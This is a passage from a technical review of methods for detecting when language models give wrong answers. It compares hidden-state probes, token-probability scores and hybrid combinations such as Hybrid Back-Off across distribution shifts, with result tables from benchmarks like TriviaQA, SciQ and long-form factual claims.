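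Other ways of combining the signals avoid the dilution. A developer can reduce the hidden states to a single probe score before combining it with the other signals, as Phillips and colleagues did with semantic entropy. The second signal is then combined with one input instead of thousands, although its weight is still learned from the old dataset. In *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) instead multiply every activation by 1 + λP, where λ is normally 1 and P is a token-probability score or, by default, a measure of agreement between sampled answers. If P is 0.6, every activation becomes 1.6 times as large, so the second signal affects every input to the classifier and cannot be removed by giving a few inputs no weight. However, with a linear classifier, this scaling could mainly strengthen or weaken the prediction from the hidden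 states, which would help little if that prediction is close to random on a new task.

### The missing comparison

Ha and Vo compare the combination with hidden states alone, but not with token-probability features alone, on either familiar or new data. Their results therefore show that these features can compensate for a failing probe, but not that the probe adds anything to them in the new domain. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends both testing a detector on a different dataset from the one it was trained on and comparing it with naive classifiers. Ha and Vo did only the first. Liu, Pan and colleagues tested token probabilities alone but not hidden states alone.

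Liu, Pan and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the missing figures, because their study and Ha and Vo's both used Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA and MMLU. On TriviaQA, average token entropy, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.773, and Ha and Vo's combination scored 0.782 after training on SQuAD. On MMLU, the probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.698, and the combination scored 0.681 after training on RACE and 0.522 after training on SWAG. Small differences mean little because the studies used different prompts and test questions, and different rules for marking TriviaQA answers correct. But 0.522 is so far below 0.698 that the combination trained on SWAG was very probably worse than its own token-probability features. On TriviaQA, those features may account for nearly all of the apparent repair.

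*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that the probe contributes much. It trained linear probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance on new datasets, but they rarely beat a simple score based on the model's output for the answer tokens. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two commonsense tests. These probes took no token-probability features as input, so combining the two could still help, but the results suggest that any gain would occur mostly under near shift, where Liu, Pan and colleagues also found one.

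A fair baseline might also need more than four or five summary numbers. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, 2026) describes a detector that needs no hidden states and uses both the tokens the model considered and their probabilities. A model that splits its probability between "big" and "huge" is less likely to be wrong than one that splits it between "big" and "small", even if the probabilities are identical. Across three open models and three question-answering datasets, the detector's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for probabilities alone. When transferred between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, it also beat LOS-Net, an existing detector, by an average of 0.04.

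Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model than Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, shows a similar pattern under near shift. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) combined hidden states and token probabilities with measurements of attention and of how much each layer contributes to the output. They trained on multi-step factual questions and tested on three sets of single-step ones. Without retrieved text in the prompt, the combination raised AUROC over hidden states alone by 0.005 on familiar data and by roughly 0.01 to 0.02 on the new datasets.

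Combining hidden states with the other internal signals predicted correctness better than semantic entropy on PopQA, but not on TriviaQA. On PopQA, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.876 for semantic entropy from ten extra samples. On TriviaQA, adding the other signals raised the AUROC of hidden states from 0.859 to 0.874, while semantic entropy alone reached 0.917.

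## Probe hybrids tested under increasing distribution shift

Ha and Vo did not test token probabilities alone, so their results don't show whether a probe still adds anything to those probabilities in a new domain. Stacey and colleagues make this comparison in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, using a framework they call ProbeDrift. They trained more than 2,000 probes and tested probes, MSP and combinations of the two on the same questions, with training data that became less and less like the test data. None of the combinations uses sampling consistency or verbalized confidence.

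### Earlier transfer tests of SAPLMA

The main probe in ProbeDrift is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced and tested on topics excluded from its training data. Its accuracy differed widely between topics, which the averages do not show. With layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the probe correctly judged 92% of the sentences about cities but only 69% of those about chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the language model was trained on less text about elements.

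Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B and tested it on negation, a change that requires no new knowledge. They trained it on other topics, then tested it on scientific facts and on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, accuracy was 81% to 83% on the ordinary sentences and 37% to 41% on the negated ones. About half of the negated sentences were true, so the probes did worse than guessing. This would happen if they partly scored the underlying fact and ignored the "not". Adding the ordinary science sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

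Servedio and colleagues trained and tested SAPLMA on language models' own answers to TriviaQA questions, leaving out one source website at a time. Average accuracy was only 56% to 59%, depending on the model and layer. They made the test deliberately hard by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts, so a probe could not do well just by recognising which questions the model usually answers correctly. Probes can use that information on most benchmarks, including those in ProbeDrift.

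### Five training sets for the same test questions

ProbeDrift has six test datasets. Three have short answers, averaging about two words. These are TriviaQA, CoQA and SciQ (science questions). The other three have long answers, averaging 37 words. These are PubMedQA (biomedical questions), XSum and CNN/DailyMail (both news articles to summarise). For each test dataset, Stacey and colleagues trained every probe five times, using 1,800 examples each time. The table shows the training data for the short-answer tests.

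| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | The test dataset's own training questions |
| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD, a set of medical questions with long answers |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, different task | SamSum, a set of conversations to summarise |

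Leave-one-out is mostly a near shift, because the nine datasets include other short-answer questions. The last two settings are far shifts. The MedQUAD setting is somewhere in between. It counts as the same task because both datasets consist of questions, but the subject and answer length change.

Stacey and colleagues measured correctness with AlignScore, a small model's graded estimate of how well an answer agrees with the reference. They used it to train and evaluate the probes, and they report PRR, which can be computed from graded scores. The language models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

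### Density-based probes and two ways to add MSP

Most of the hybrids in ProbeDrift come from Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. Their probes measure how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of good training answers. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

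where h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the good answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two activations vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10. A value 5 above average adds 25 to the distance for the first activation and only 0.25 for the second, where such values are common.

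The probe called SATMD works in four steps:

1. Collect the hidden states of all tokens in good training answers, and compute μ and Σ for each layer.
2. For another answer, compute the distance of each token at each layer, then average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
3. Compress these numbers into ten.
4. Use a linear regression to predict the quality of the answer from the ten numbers.

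Vazhentsev and colleagues fit the regression on answers they did not use to compute μ and Σ, the same precaution as using held-out scores in stacking. A variant, SATRMD, subtracts the distance to a background collection of text, so that a token is not treated as suspicious merely for being unusual when it is just as unusual in the background text.

The simpler hybrids, SATMD-MSP and SATRMD-MSP, add MSP to the regression as an eleventh input. The others, HUQ-SATMD and HUQ-SATRMD, use the HUQ gate. When the density-based probe gives an answer a low uncertainty score, HUQ treats the answer as familiar and ranks it by MSP alone. When the score is high, HUQ uses a weighted average of the answer's probe and MSP ranks. The developer tunes the cut-offs and the weight on training data.

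On familiar data, the combination can be much better than either signal alone. With Llama on the multiple-choice test MMLU, Vazhentsev and colleagues found a PRR of 0.82 for SATRMD-MSP, compared with 0.50 for SATRMD and 0.41 for MSP.

They also ran a leave-one-out test with Llama. HUQ-SATRMD had the best average rank, ahead of MSP, but nearly all of its advantage came from two of the five datasets. It scored 0.77 against MSP's 0.41 on MMLU, and 0.64 against 0.58 on SciQ. The other three datasets gave five comparisons, because some used two measures of quality, and in these HUQ-SATRMD scored between 0.04 lower and 0.01 higher than MSP. The MMLU result is a success on a new format, since none of the training datasets was multiple choice, but it is puzzling because HUQ-SATRMD had scored only 0.61 when trained on MMLU itself. ProbeDrift uses MMLU only for training, so it does not retest this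 case.

### Results on short answers

The table gives the PRRs for Llama in ProbeDrift, averaged over the three short-answer datasets. MSP requires no training, so its score is the same in every setting.

| Predictor | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
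| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| SATMD-MSP | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| SATRMD-MSP | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

SAPLMA beats MSP on familiar data but falls below it in every other setting. HUQ-SATMD loses nothing in the leave-one-out test, but its PRR drops to 0.25 at the farthest shift, a decline that leave-one-out testing alone would not have shown. Gemma's results are similar.

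| Predictor | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| SATMD | 0.41 | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| SATRMD | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| SATMD-MSP | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.41 |
| SATRMD-MSP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
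| HUQ-SATMD | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Testing four hybrids on two models in four shifted settings gives 32 comparisons outside the training distribution. The hybrid beats the density-based probe it contains in 23 of them but beats MSP in only one. A developer who compared these hybrids only with their probes would conclude that combining the signals usually helps under shift, even though MSP alone would almost always have been better.

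The single win, by HUQ-SATMD with Llama in the leave-one-out test, is only 0.02, and it disappears with other measures of correctness. HUQ-SATMD scored 0.60 against 0.63 for MSP when Stacey and colleagues judged answers by word overlap with the reference, and 0.66 against 0.69 when they required an exact match.

The hybrids carry this risk for little gain on in-distribution data, where their largest advantage over MSP is 0.04, or 0.08 with the word-overlap measure. By contrast, Chauhan and colleagues' ensembles of output scores usually beat their best component on a companion dataset, but that shift was milder and the ensembles included no trained probes.

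### Why the hybrids do not fall back on MSP

Each hybrid takes MSP as an input, so in principle it could match MSP's score. It does not, probably because its weights were learned from data on which MSP behaved differently.

The MedQUAD setting is the clearest example for HUQ. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained and tested on MedQUAD with Llama, SATMD had a PRR of 0.55 and MSP had 0.36, so a mixing weight tuned on MedQUAD should give more weight to the probe. On the short-answer datasets, the MedQUAD-trained SATMD had a PRR of −0.15 and HUQ-SATMD had −0.14, so adding MSP made almost no difference. The earlier worked example of old weights in a new domain shows the same failure. In the leave-one-out setting, the training data include short-answer questions on which MSP does well, so the tuned weight probably favours MSP.

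Hybrids that use MSP as a feature also have a scale problem, because MSP shrinks with answer length. At a probability of 0.8 per token, a two-token answer scores 0.64 and a 100-token answer scores about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The feature is practically always zero on long training answers, so a regression trained on them can learn almost nothing about how to weight MSP on short answers.

SATRMD-MSP with Gemma is the best of these hybrids at the farthest shift, with a PRR of 0.52 after training only on SamSum. This is much better than SATRMD alone (0.34) but well below MSP (0.64). The result also looks fragile, because the same hybrid scored only 0.24 when trained on a mixture of SamSum and two other summarisation datasets.

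That example also shows that the five settings are not in strict order of difficulty. For both models, SAPLMA does worse when trained on MedQUAD than when trained on summaries, although MedQUAD is nominally the same task as the test. The subject, answer length and number of training datasets all change between settings, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these effects.

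### How much a better probe helps

Some design choices affect a probe's performance much more under distribution shift than on familiar data. With Llama, moving SAPLMA from the middle layer to the last lowered its in-distribution PRR from 0.63 to 0.54. After training on the three summarisation datasets, the same change lowered it from 0.35 to −0.14. ProbeDrift's SAPLMA averages the hidden states over all tokens in the answer, whereas the original uses only the last token. In a smaller test with six language models, the two versions had almost the same in-distribution PRR (0.59 and 0.57), but after training on summaries, averaging scored 0.20 and the last token 0.08.

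Such details may explain a large disagreement between the two papers. In leave-one-out tests on SciQ with Llama, Vazhentsev and colleagues report a PRR of 0.09 for a middle-layer SAPLMA probe, while Stacey and colleagues report 0.57, or 0.51 averaged over five training runs. Comparing a hybrid with the weaker version would greatly overstate how much the hybrid improves on probes.

More elaborate probes did not transfer better. Uhead is a small transformer that combines attention patterns with token probabilities. With Llama, both versions matched SAPLMA's 0.63 on familiar data but scored 0.08 and −0.36 at the farthest shift. Extra training data did not reliably help either. When SAPLMA was trained on summaries, its PRR on a subset of three datasets was 0.30 with the usual 1,800 examples, 0.17 with twice as many and 0.32 with four times as many.

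Variation between training runs explains some of that unevenness. Most of the ProbeDrift results come from a single run. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the SAPLMA tests on this subset five times, the average fell from 0.36 to 0.31 for leave-one-out and from 0.30 to 0.22 after training on summaries, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. Small differences between hybrids under far shift therefore mean little, but the gap between SAPLMA and MSP is too large for variation between runs to explain.

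The choice of correctness measure has a larger effect. With GPT-5 as the judge, SAPLMA's short-answer PRR for Llama fell from 0.68 in-distribution to 0.45 at the farthest shift, so it kept about two-thirds of its score, compared with half under AlignScore. Stacey and colleagues compared all the methods using the other three measures, so it is unclear how much of the gap to MSP would remain with GPT-5 as the judge.

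### The signal survives but the mapping does not

Probes fail on new datasets even though the hidden states there still hold information about correctness, as retrained linear probes confirm. Stacey and colleagues illustrate this with a method that compresses Llama's middle-layer hidden states into two numbers chosen to predict AlignScore. When the method was fitted on SciQ, its predictions for new SciQ answers had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the actual AlignScores. When it was fitted on the three summarisation datasets, the correlation was 0.55 on the training data but only 0.25 on SciQ. The SciQ answers and their hidden states were the same in both tests, so the drop came from what the method had learned. On TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.54 after fitting on TriviaQA and 0.27 after fitting on summaries.

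A developer can therefore restore much of a probe's accuracy by retraining it on labelled answers from the new domain. Without such labels, a method that combines the probe with other signals can only try to detect that the probe has become unreliable and give it less weight.

### Hybrid Back-Off

Stacey and colleagues propose a method that does this, called Hybrid Back-Off (HBO). It combines the middle-layer SAPLMA probe with MSP and reduces the probe's weight for answers far from the training data:

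1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the new answer from the training data.
2. Rank this distance among the distances of the N training answers, starting from the smallest, and divide the rank r by the total number of distances: R = r / (N + 1).
3. Set MSP's weight to R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and to 1 otherwise. The probe receives the remaining weight.
4. Convert the probe's and MSP's uncertainty scores to ranks within the test set, on a scale from 0 to 1.
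5. Take the weighted average of the two ranks:

U = w · U_MSP + (1 − w) · U_probe

where w is MSP's weight.

Suppose an answer's distance ranks 360th among 1,801, so R is 0.20. MSP's weight is then 0.70 and the probe's is 0.30. If the answer's uncertainty rank is 0.40 by MSP and 0.90 by the probe, the combined score is 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.55. If the distance ranked 1,000th instead, the probe would have no weight and the score would be 0.40.

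The probe never gets more than half the weight. If new answers from the training domain have the same spread of distances as the training answers, about half of them will use MSP alone, and the probe's average weight will be one-eighth. HBO also uses distance in the opposite way from HUQ. HUQ brings its density-based probe into the ranking when the probe's score is high, because it treats a high score as evidence that the answer is wrong, whereas HBO treats a large distance as evidence that the probe is unreliable.

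The table gives HBO's PRRs on short answers.

| Model | Predictor | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | All three larger shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SAPLMA | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| Llama | MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama | HBO | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemma | SAPLMA | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Gemma | MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | HBO | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On familiar data, HBO beats its best component by 0.03 for both models. Under the three larger shifts, its score equals MSP's to two decimals because nearly every test answer is far enough from the training data that HBO uses MSP alone. This fallback is useful to a developer who does not know when the domain will change, but it is not evidence that a probe adds anything on a different kind of task.

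Only the leave-one-out setting tests whether the combination itself transfers, and the results there differ by model. HBO scores 0.04 higher than MSP with Llama and 0.03 lower with Gemma. Gemma's probe was much weaker than MSP in this setting (0.35 against 0.64), but it still influenced some of the scores under the distance rule. Distance can indicate that an answer is unfamiliar but not how much worse the probe has become.

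The gain with Llama may also be slightly overstated, because Stacey and colleagues used SciQ to choose between two versions of the method. On SciQ, HBO scored 0.64 in the leave-one-out test and MSP scored 0.58. On the other two datasets, HBO averaged 0.59 and MSP averaged 0.57. The version they rejected sets MSP's weight to R, so the probe can have almost all the weight for the most familiar answers. Its leave-one-out PRR over all three datasets was 0.55, slightly below MSP's, so guaranteeing MSP at least half the weight seems to matter under near shift.

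HBO also needs the whole test set before it can score any answer, because it ranks each uncertainty score against the others. This does not affect PRR, which ranks the answers anyway, but a chatbot has to assess answers one at a time. HUQ avoids the problem by ranking new answers against a stored part of the training data. HBO could do the same, though in a new domain many scores might fall near one end of the stored range, where their ranks would barely differ.

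### Long answers

HBO relies on MSP being a good predictor in the new domain, which it is not on long answers. The table gives the average PRR over PubMedQA, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. For the two summarisation datasets, the different-task settings train on questions instead of summaries.

| Model | Predictor | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
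|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SAPLMA | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Llama | MSP | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Llama | HBO | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Gemma | SAPLMA | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | MSP | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Gemma | HBO | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

On familiar data, adding MSP lowers the probe's PRR from 0.32 to 0.20 for Llama and to 0.03 for Gemma. Under shift, HBO moves weight from a probe that barely works to a signal that is no better than chance.

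Part of MSP's failure comes from answer length. Some PubMedQA answers consist only of "yes" or "no". These get low AlignScores but tend to have a high MSP because they are short. With Gemma, MSP had a PRR of −0.21 on PubMedQA, while a score that averages over tokens had 0.20. Length cannot explain all of the failure, since both had a negative PRR on XSum.

AlignScore may also be a poor measure of long answers. When Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge for both training and evaluation, SAPLMA's PRR on PubMedQA with Llama was 0.69 in-distribution, 0.31 for leave-one-out and 0.46 after training on summaries. With AlignScore, the figures were 0.39, 0.04 and 0.19. The probe trained on GPT-5's judgements but evaluated with AlignScore scored −0.08 in-distribution, so the two measures evidently rate long answers differently. Whether a probe appears to transfer to long text therefore depends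 heavily on who or what labels the answers.

Replacing MSP with sampling consistency would not have made HBO perform well under AlignScore. The best sampling-based scores had an average PRR of only 0.10 on long answers for Llama and 0.07 for Gemma. On short answers, semantic entropy scored 0.51 and 0.53, somewhat below MSP.

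## Combined features moved from short-answer benchmarks to long factual text

The ProbeDrift hybrids pair a probe only with MSP, so they don't test whether other internal features would transfer better. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 sets of features under the same training procedure, then applied a few to long factual text. Their combinations join hidden states or attention with token probabilities, but none includes sampling consistency or verbalized confidence.

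### Nineteen feature sets, one training procedure

The experiment used seven benchmarks in three answer formats: short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes or no (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). Five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered about 1,000 questions from each. For every model, benchmark and feature set, Srey and colleagues trained a linear probe on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. These features matter most here:

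- Raw hidden states, either from the last layer at the last token or averaged over all tokens and layers.
- Attention, the weight that each of the model's attention heads puts on the two tokens before the current one.
- The lookback ratio, which compares each head's average weight on a token of the prompt with its average weight on a token of the answer so far.
- Top-m probabilities, the ten highest next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer. A layer-by-layer version computes the same ten numbers from the hidden states of every layer.
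- Internal variance, which has only three numbers: circular variance, covariance determinant and token entropy.

Internal variance is based on the idea that the hidden states at a model's different layers differ more when the model is uncertain. Circular variance measures how much these states differ in direction. It is 0 when they all point the same way and 0.29 for two states at right angles. The covariance determinant also reflects how large the differences are. Token entropy adds the uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities.

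Srey and colleagues also added MSP to attention and to SATMD, the density-based probe from ProbeDrift. Their "MSP" averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them.

### Different kinds of signal on familiar data

On familiar data, combining different kinds of signal improved predictions more reliably than adding more of the same kind. Averaged over the five models, a probe on the hidden states of every layer had an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.819 for a probe on the last layer alone. Adding MSP, a single number, raised AUROC from 0.812 to 0.820 for attention and from 0.648 to 0.660 for SATMD.

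These gains are small, and no combination had the highest AUROC. The averaged hidden state alone had 0.828, and the lookback ratio alone had 0.824. Srey and colleagues did not add MSP to either, because testing every pair would have taken too many experiments.

### The same features in another answer format

For the transfer tests, Srey and colleagues trained each probe on one benchmark and tested it on the other six. The table gives the average AUROC for combinations, their components and, at the end, two raw features. The transfer figures are for Qwen3 8B only, so comparisons across a row are approximate.

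| Features | In-distribution, five models | Other benchmark, same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| MSP | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| Attention + MSP | 0.820 | 0.778 | 0.567 |
| SATMD | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |
| SATMD + MSP | 0.660 | 0.578 | 0.515 |
| Circular variance | 0.515 | 0.613 | 0.584 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Token entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |
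| Internal variance (all three) | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Averaged hidden state | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |

Attention combined with MSP beats its best component only when the format stays the same. The margin is 0.009 on familiar data and 0.004 on another benchmark in the same format, but in a different format the combination scores 0.004 below MSP alone. Like most of the ProbeDrift hybrids, it still beats the probe it contains, by 0.037 in the new format. SATMD + MSP scores below MSP even on another benchmark in the same format.

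Internal variance is the exception, losing almost nothing in a different format. There it ranks first of all 19 feature sets and beats its best component by 0.084. But the table makes its components look weaker than they are. A probe with a single input only has to learn whether high values mean right or wrong, and Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different benchmarks sometimes learned opposite directions. Token entropy's 0.389 would be 0.611 with the direction reversed. An earlier paper, *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used entropy without training, always treating high entropy as a sign of error. On a partly overlapping set of benchmarks, entropy averaged 0.66 to 0.68 and MSP averaged 0.65 to 0.66. A fair standard for a combination in a new format is therefore probably higher than the table's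 0.571.

The ranking of individual features also depends on the model. It changed substantially with Gemma 3 12B, although raw hidden states and attention again lost much of their advantage in a new format.

The lookback ratio's fall from 0.821 to 0.547 may come partly from its use of average attention per token, which depends on prompt length. If a head puts 60% of its attention on a 20-token question and 40% on four tokens of the answer, the averages are 0.03 and 0.10, and the ratio is 0.03 / 0.13 = 0.23. With a 200-token prompt, the same split gives a ratio of 0.03. Prompts might be that long on BoolQ, where each question comes with a passage. A probe trained on short questions would then receive ratios far below those it was trained on, whether or not the answer was correct.

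### Why larger probes transferred worse

Srey and colleagues also tried two larger probes: a neural network with 32 hidden units and a convolutional network. On familiar data, these improved predictions from weak features such as internal variance but helped little with hidden states and attention. On other benchmarks they generally did worse than linear probes, which Srey and colleagues attribute to patterns specific to the training dataset.

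In a test on long text, Srey and colleagues trained a linear probe and a neural network on Qwen3 8B's last hidden state, using 128 labelled claims from biographies. On other claims from the same biography set, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.737 and the linear probe 0.724. The neural network did worse than the linear probe on all eight of the other sets of texts, averaging 0.572 against 0.608. The linear probe has 4,096 inputs, so it already has far more weights than there were training labels. The neural network has about 131,000 weights and can also learn interactions between activations, many of which will hold only among the training claims.

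Extra labels from one domain also helped mostly in that domain. Increasing the number of labeled biography claims from 64 to 256 raised the linear probe's AUROC by 0.13 on that set of biographies and by 0.04 elsewhere.

### From benchmark answers to single claims

In the second experiment, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from the seven benchmarks and applied them to long text without further training. Three models wrote up to 512 tokens about each of 500 people, places, works and events, in nine domains. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split the texts into single factual claims, roughly 500 to 1,000 per domain, and GPT-5.4 Mini labelled them true or false. The test data therefore differed from the training data in subject, answer length, unit of assessment and source of the labels.

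They built two simple ensembles that combine their members without learned weights. One averages over tasks, using three internal-variance probes, each trained on one of the three answer formats. The other averages over features, using pooled probes on the lookback ratio, layer-by-layer top-m probabilities and internal variance. The table gives the average AUROC over eight domains, excluding the biographies used to train the comparison probes. The methods in the last three rows need no training. Energy is a score computed from the model's outputs before they are converted to probabilities.

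| Predictor | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Layer-by-layer top-m | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Ensemble over features | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| Ensemble over tasks | 0.649 | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
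| Token entropy | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Energy | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.616 |

No class of method was best for all three models. A benchmark-trained probe came first for Qwen, energy and semantic entropy for Gemma, and the ensemble over tasks for Llama. Most of the differences among the leading methods are close to the standard error of about 0.01. The ensemble over features beat semantic entropy by 0.005 for Qwen and 0.026 for Llama, but lost by 0.011 for Gemma. It used one generated text instead of five extra samples. Most of the experiments described so far used ten samples, so semantic entropy might do better with more than five.

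The ensemble over features did not clearly improve on its components. Its average AUROC was 0.009 higher than the best component's for Gemma, equal for Llama and 0.014 lower for Qwen. It beat its best component in eight of the 24 pairings of model and domain. It also did not improve on token entropy, which needs no labels. Averaged over the three models, the ensemble scored 0.649 and token entropy scored 0.650.

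Token entropy is also one of the three inputs to internal variance, and alone it did at least as well as internal variance for every model. The two scores were close in most domains, and internal variance was higher in only 10 of the 24 pairings. Internal variance no longer had the large advantage over its components that it had in the benchmark tests.

Some features scored near or below chance in some domains. With Gemma, the lookback ratio scored between 0.44 and 0.50 in all eight domains. The ensemble of features scored between 0.54, on Gemma's claims about books, and 0.78, on Qwen's claims about films. The 0.54 is imprecise because only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were false. The labels for these eight domains are also less certain than those for the training biographies, because GPT-5.4 Mini judged the claims without reference text.

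Part of the loss comes from training on short answers. Srey and colleagues trained comparison probes on just 256 claims from long biographies. With all three models, the comparison probes for the last hidden state and for the lookback ratio did better on the other eight domains than probes trained on 7,000 benchmark answers. The benchmark probes were better by 0.05 to 0.07 for layer-by-layer top-m probabilities, and better or about equal for internal variance. Raw features evidently depend more on the format of the training answers.

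In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry with probes that use only hidden states. Probes trained on long text also worked well on short answers, but probes trained on short answers did worse on long text than those trained on it. Their long-text probe for Llama 3.3 70B detected invented names, dates and citations with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Training on long text is not enough when the task changes too, since the same kind of probe performed near chance on the long answers in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. Chauhan and colleagues combined output scores into claim-level ensembles that did beat their best component, but they learned the weights from long text.

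The features can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. On claims written by Qwen3 8B, the ensemble over features scored 0.694 with features from Qwen3 4B and 0.673 with features from Qwen3 8B itself. It scored only 0.623 with features from Gemma, so performance depends on which model reads the text. Some of what these probes detect is probably in the text itself, as with the random forest that used Gemma's activations to judge Llama 2's answers.

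### Compressing the internal signal or adding another

Internal variance both compresses the hidden states and combines them with entropy. The earlier paper by Srey and colleagues helps separate the effects of these two steps. Using Ministral 8B and seven benchmarks, they trained a small transformer on the features of every token in an answer, then tested it on the benchmark it was trained on and on the others.

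| Features for each token | In-distribution | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, reduced to ten numbers | 0.712 | 0.494 |
| Internal variance | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.587 |

Adding hidden states to internal variance raised AUROC by 0.006 on familiar data and lowered it by 0.019 on other data. Reducing the hidden states to ten numbers lowered performance to chance, so compression alone was not enough. Those numbers keep what varies most among the hidden states, which may be the topic or the wording. Internal variance discards the directions that identify a topic and measures only how much the layers differ.

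The correctness labels behind these figures are somewhat noisy. Srey and colleagues marked TriviaQA and SciQ answers by word overlap with the reference. They later found that such labels agreed with a human on only 55% of a sample of SciQ answers, compared with 94% for a language-model judge.

Adding hidden states can make a probe worse even when the domain stays the same. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of Uhead, the probe on attention and token probabilities that ProbeDrift also tested. On new biographies, adding hidden states lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.642 to 0.589. This measure is higher when false claims rank above true ones. The versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, whereas versions with attention sometimes showed no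 overfitting after ten.

Compressing the features removes inputs from which a probe could learn patterns specific to its training data. Adding a signal can have a similar effect if it makes the probe rely less on those inputs. This is unlikely with attention + MSP, because for Qwen3 8B the probe receives only one MSP value alongside 2,304 attention values. The few token-probability features in Ha and Vo's forests are similarly outnumbered.

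Combining signals may work better when each one is already compressed. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) reduced hidden states and attention to measures of how much they change between layers, and combined these with summaries of token probabilities. It tested six models on short answers in English and Arabic, changing the dataset, the language or both. Averaged over models, the combined features beat the hidden-state summaries alone by 0.03 to 0.06 AUROC in every setting. They also beat each single group of features in nearly every setting, though the attention summaries alone were better by 0.006 when only the language changed.

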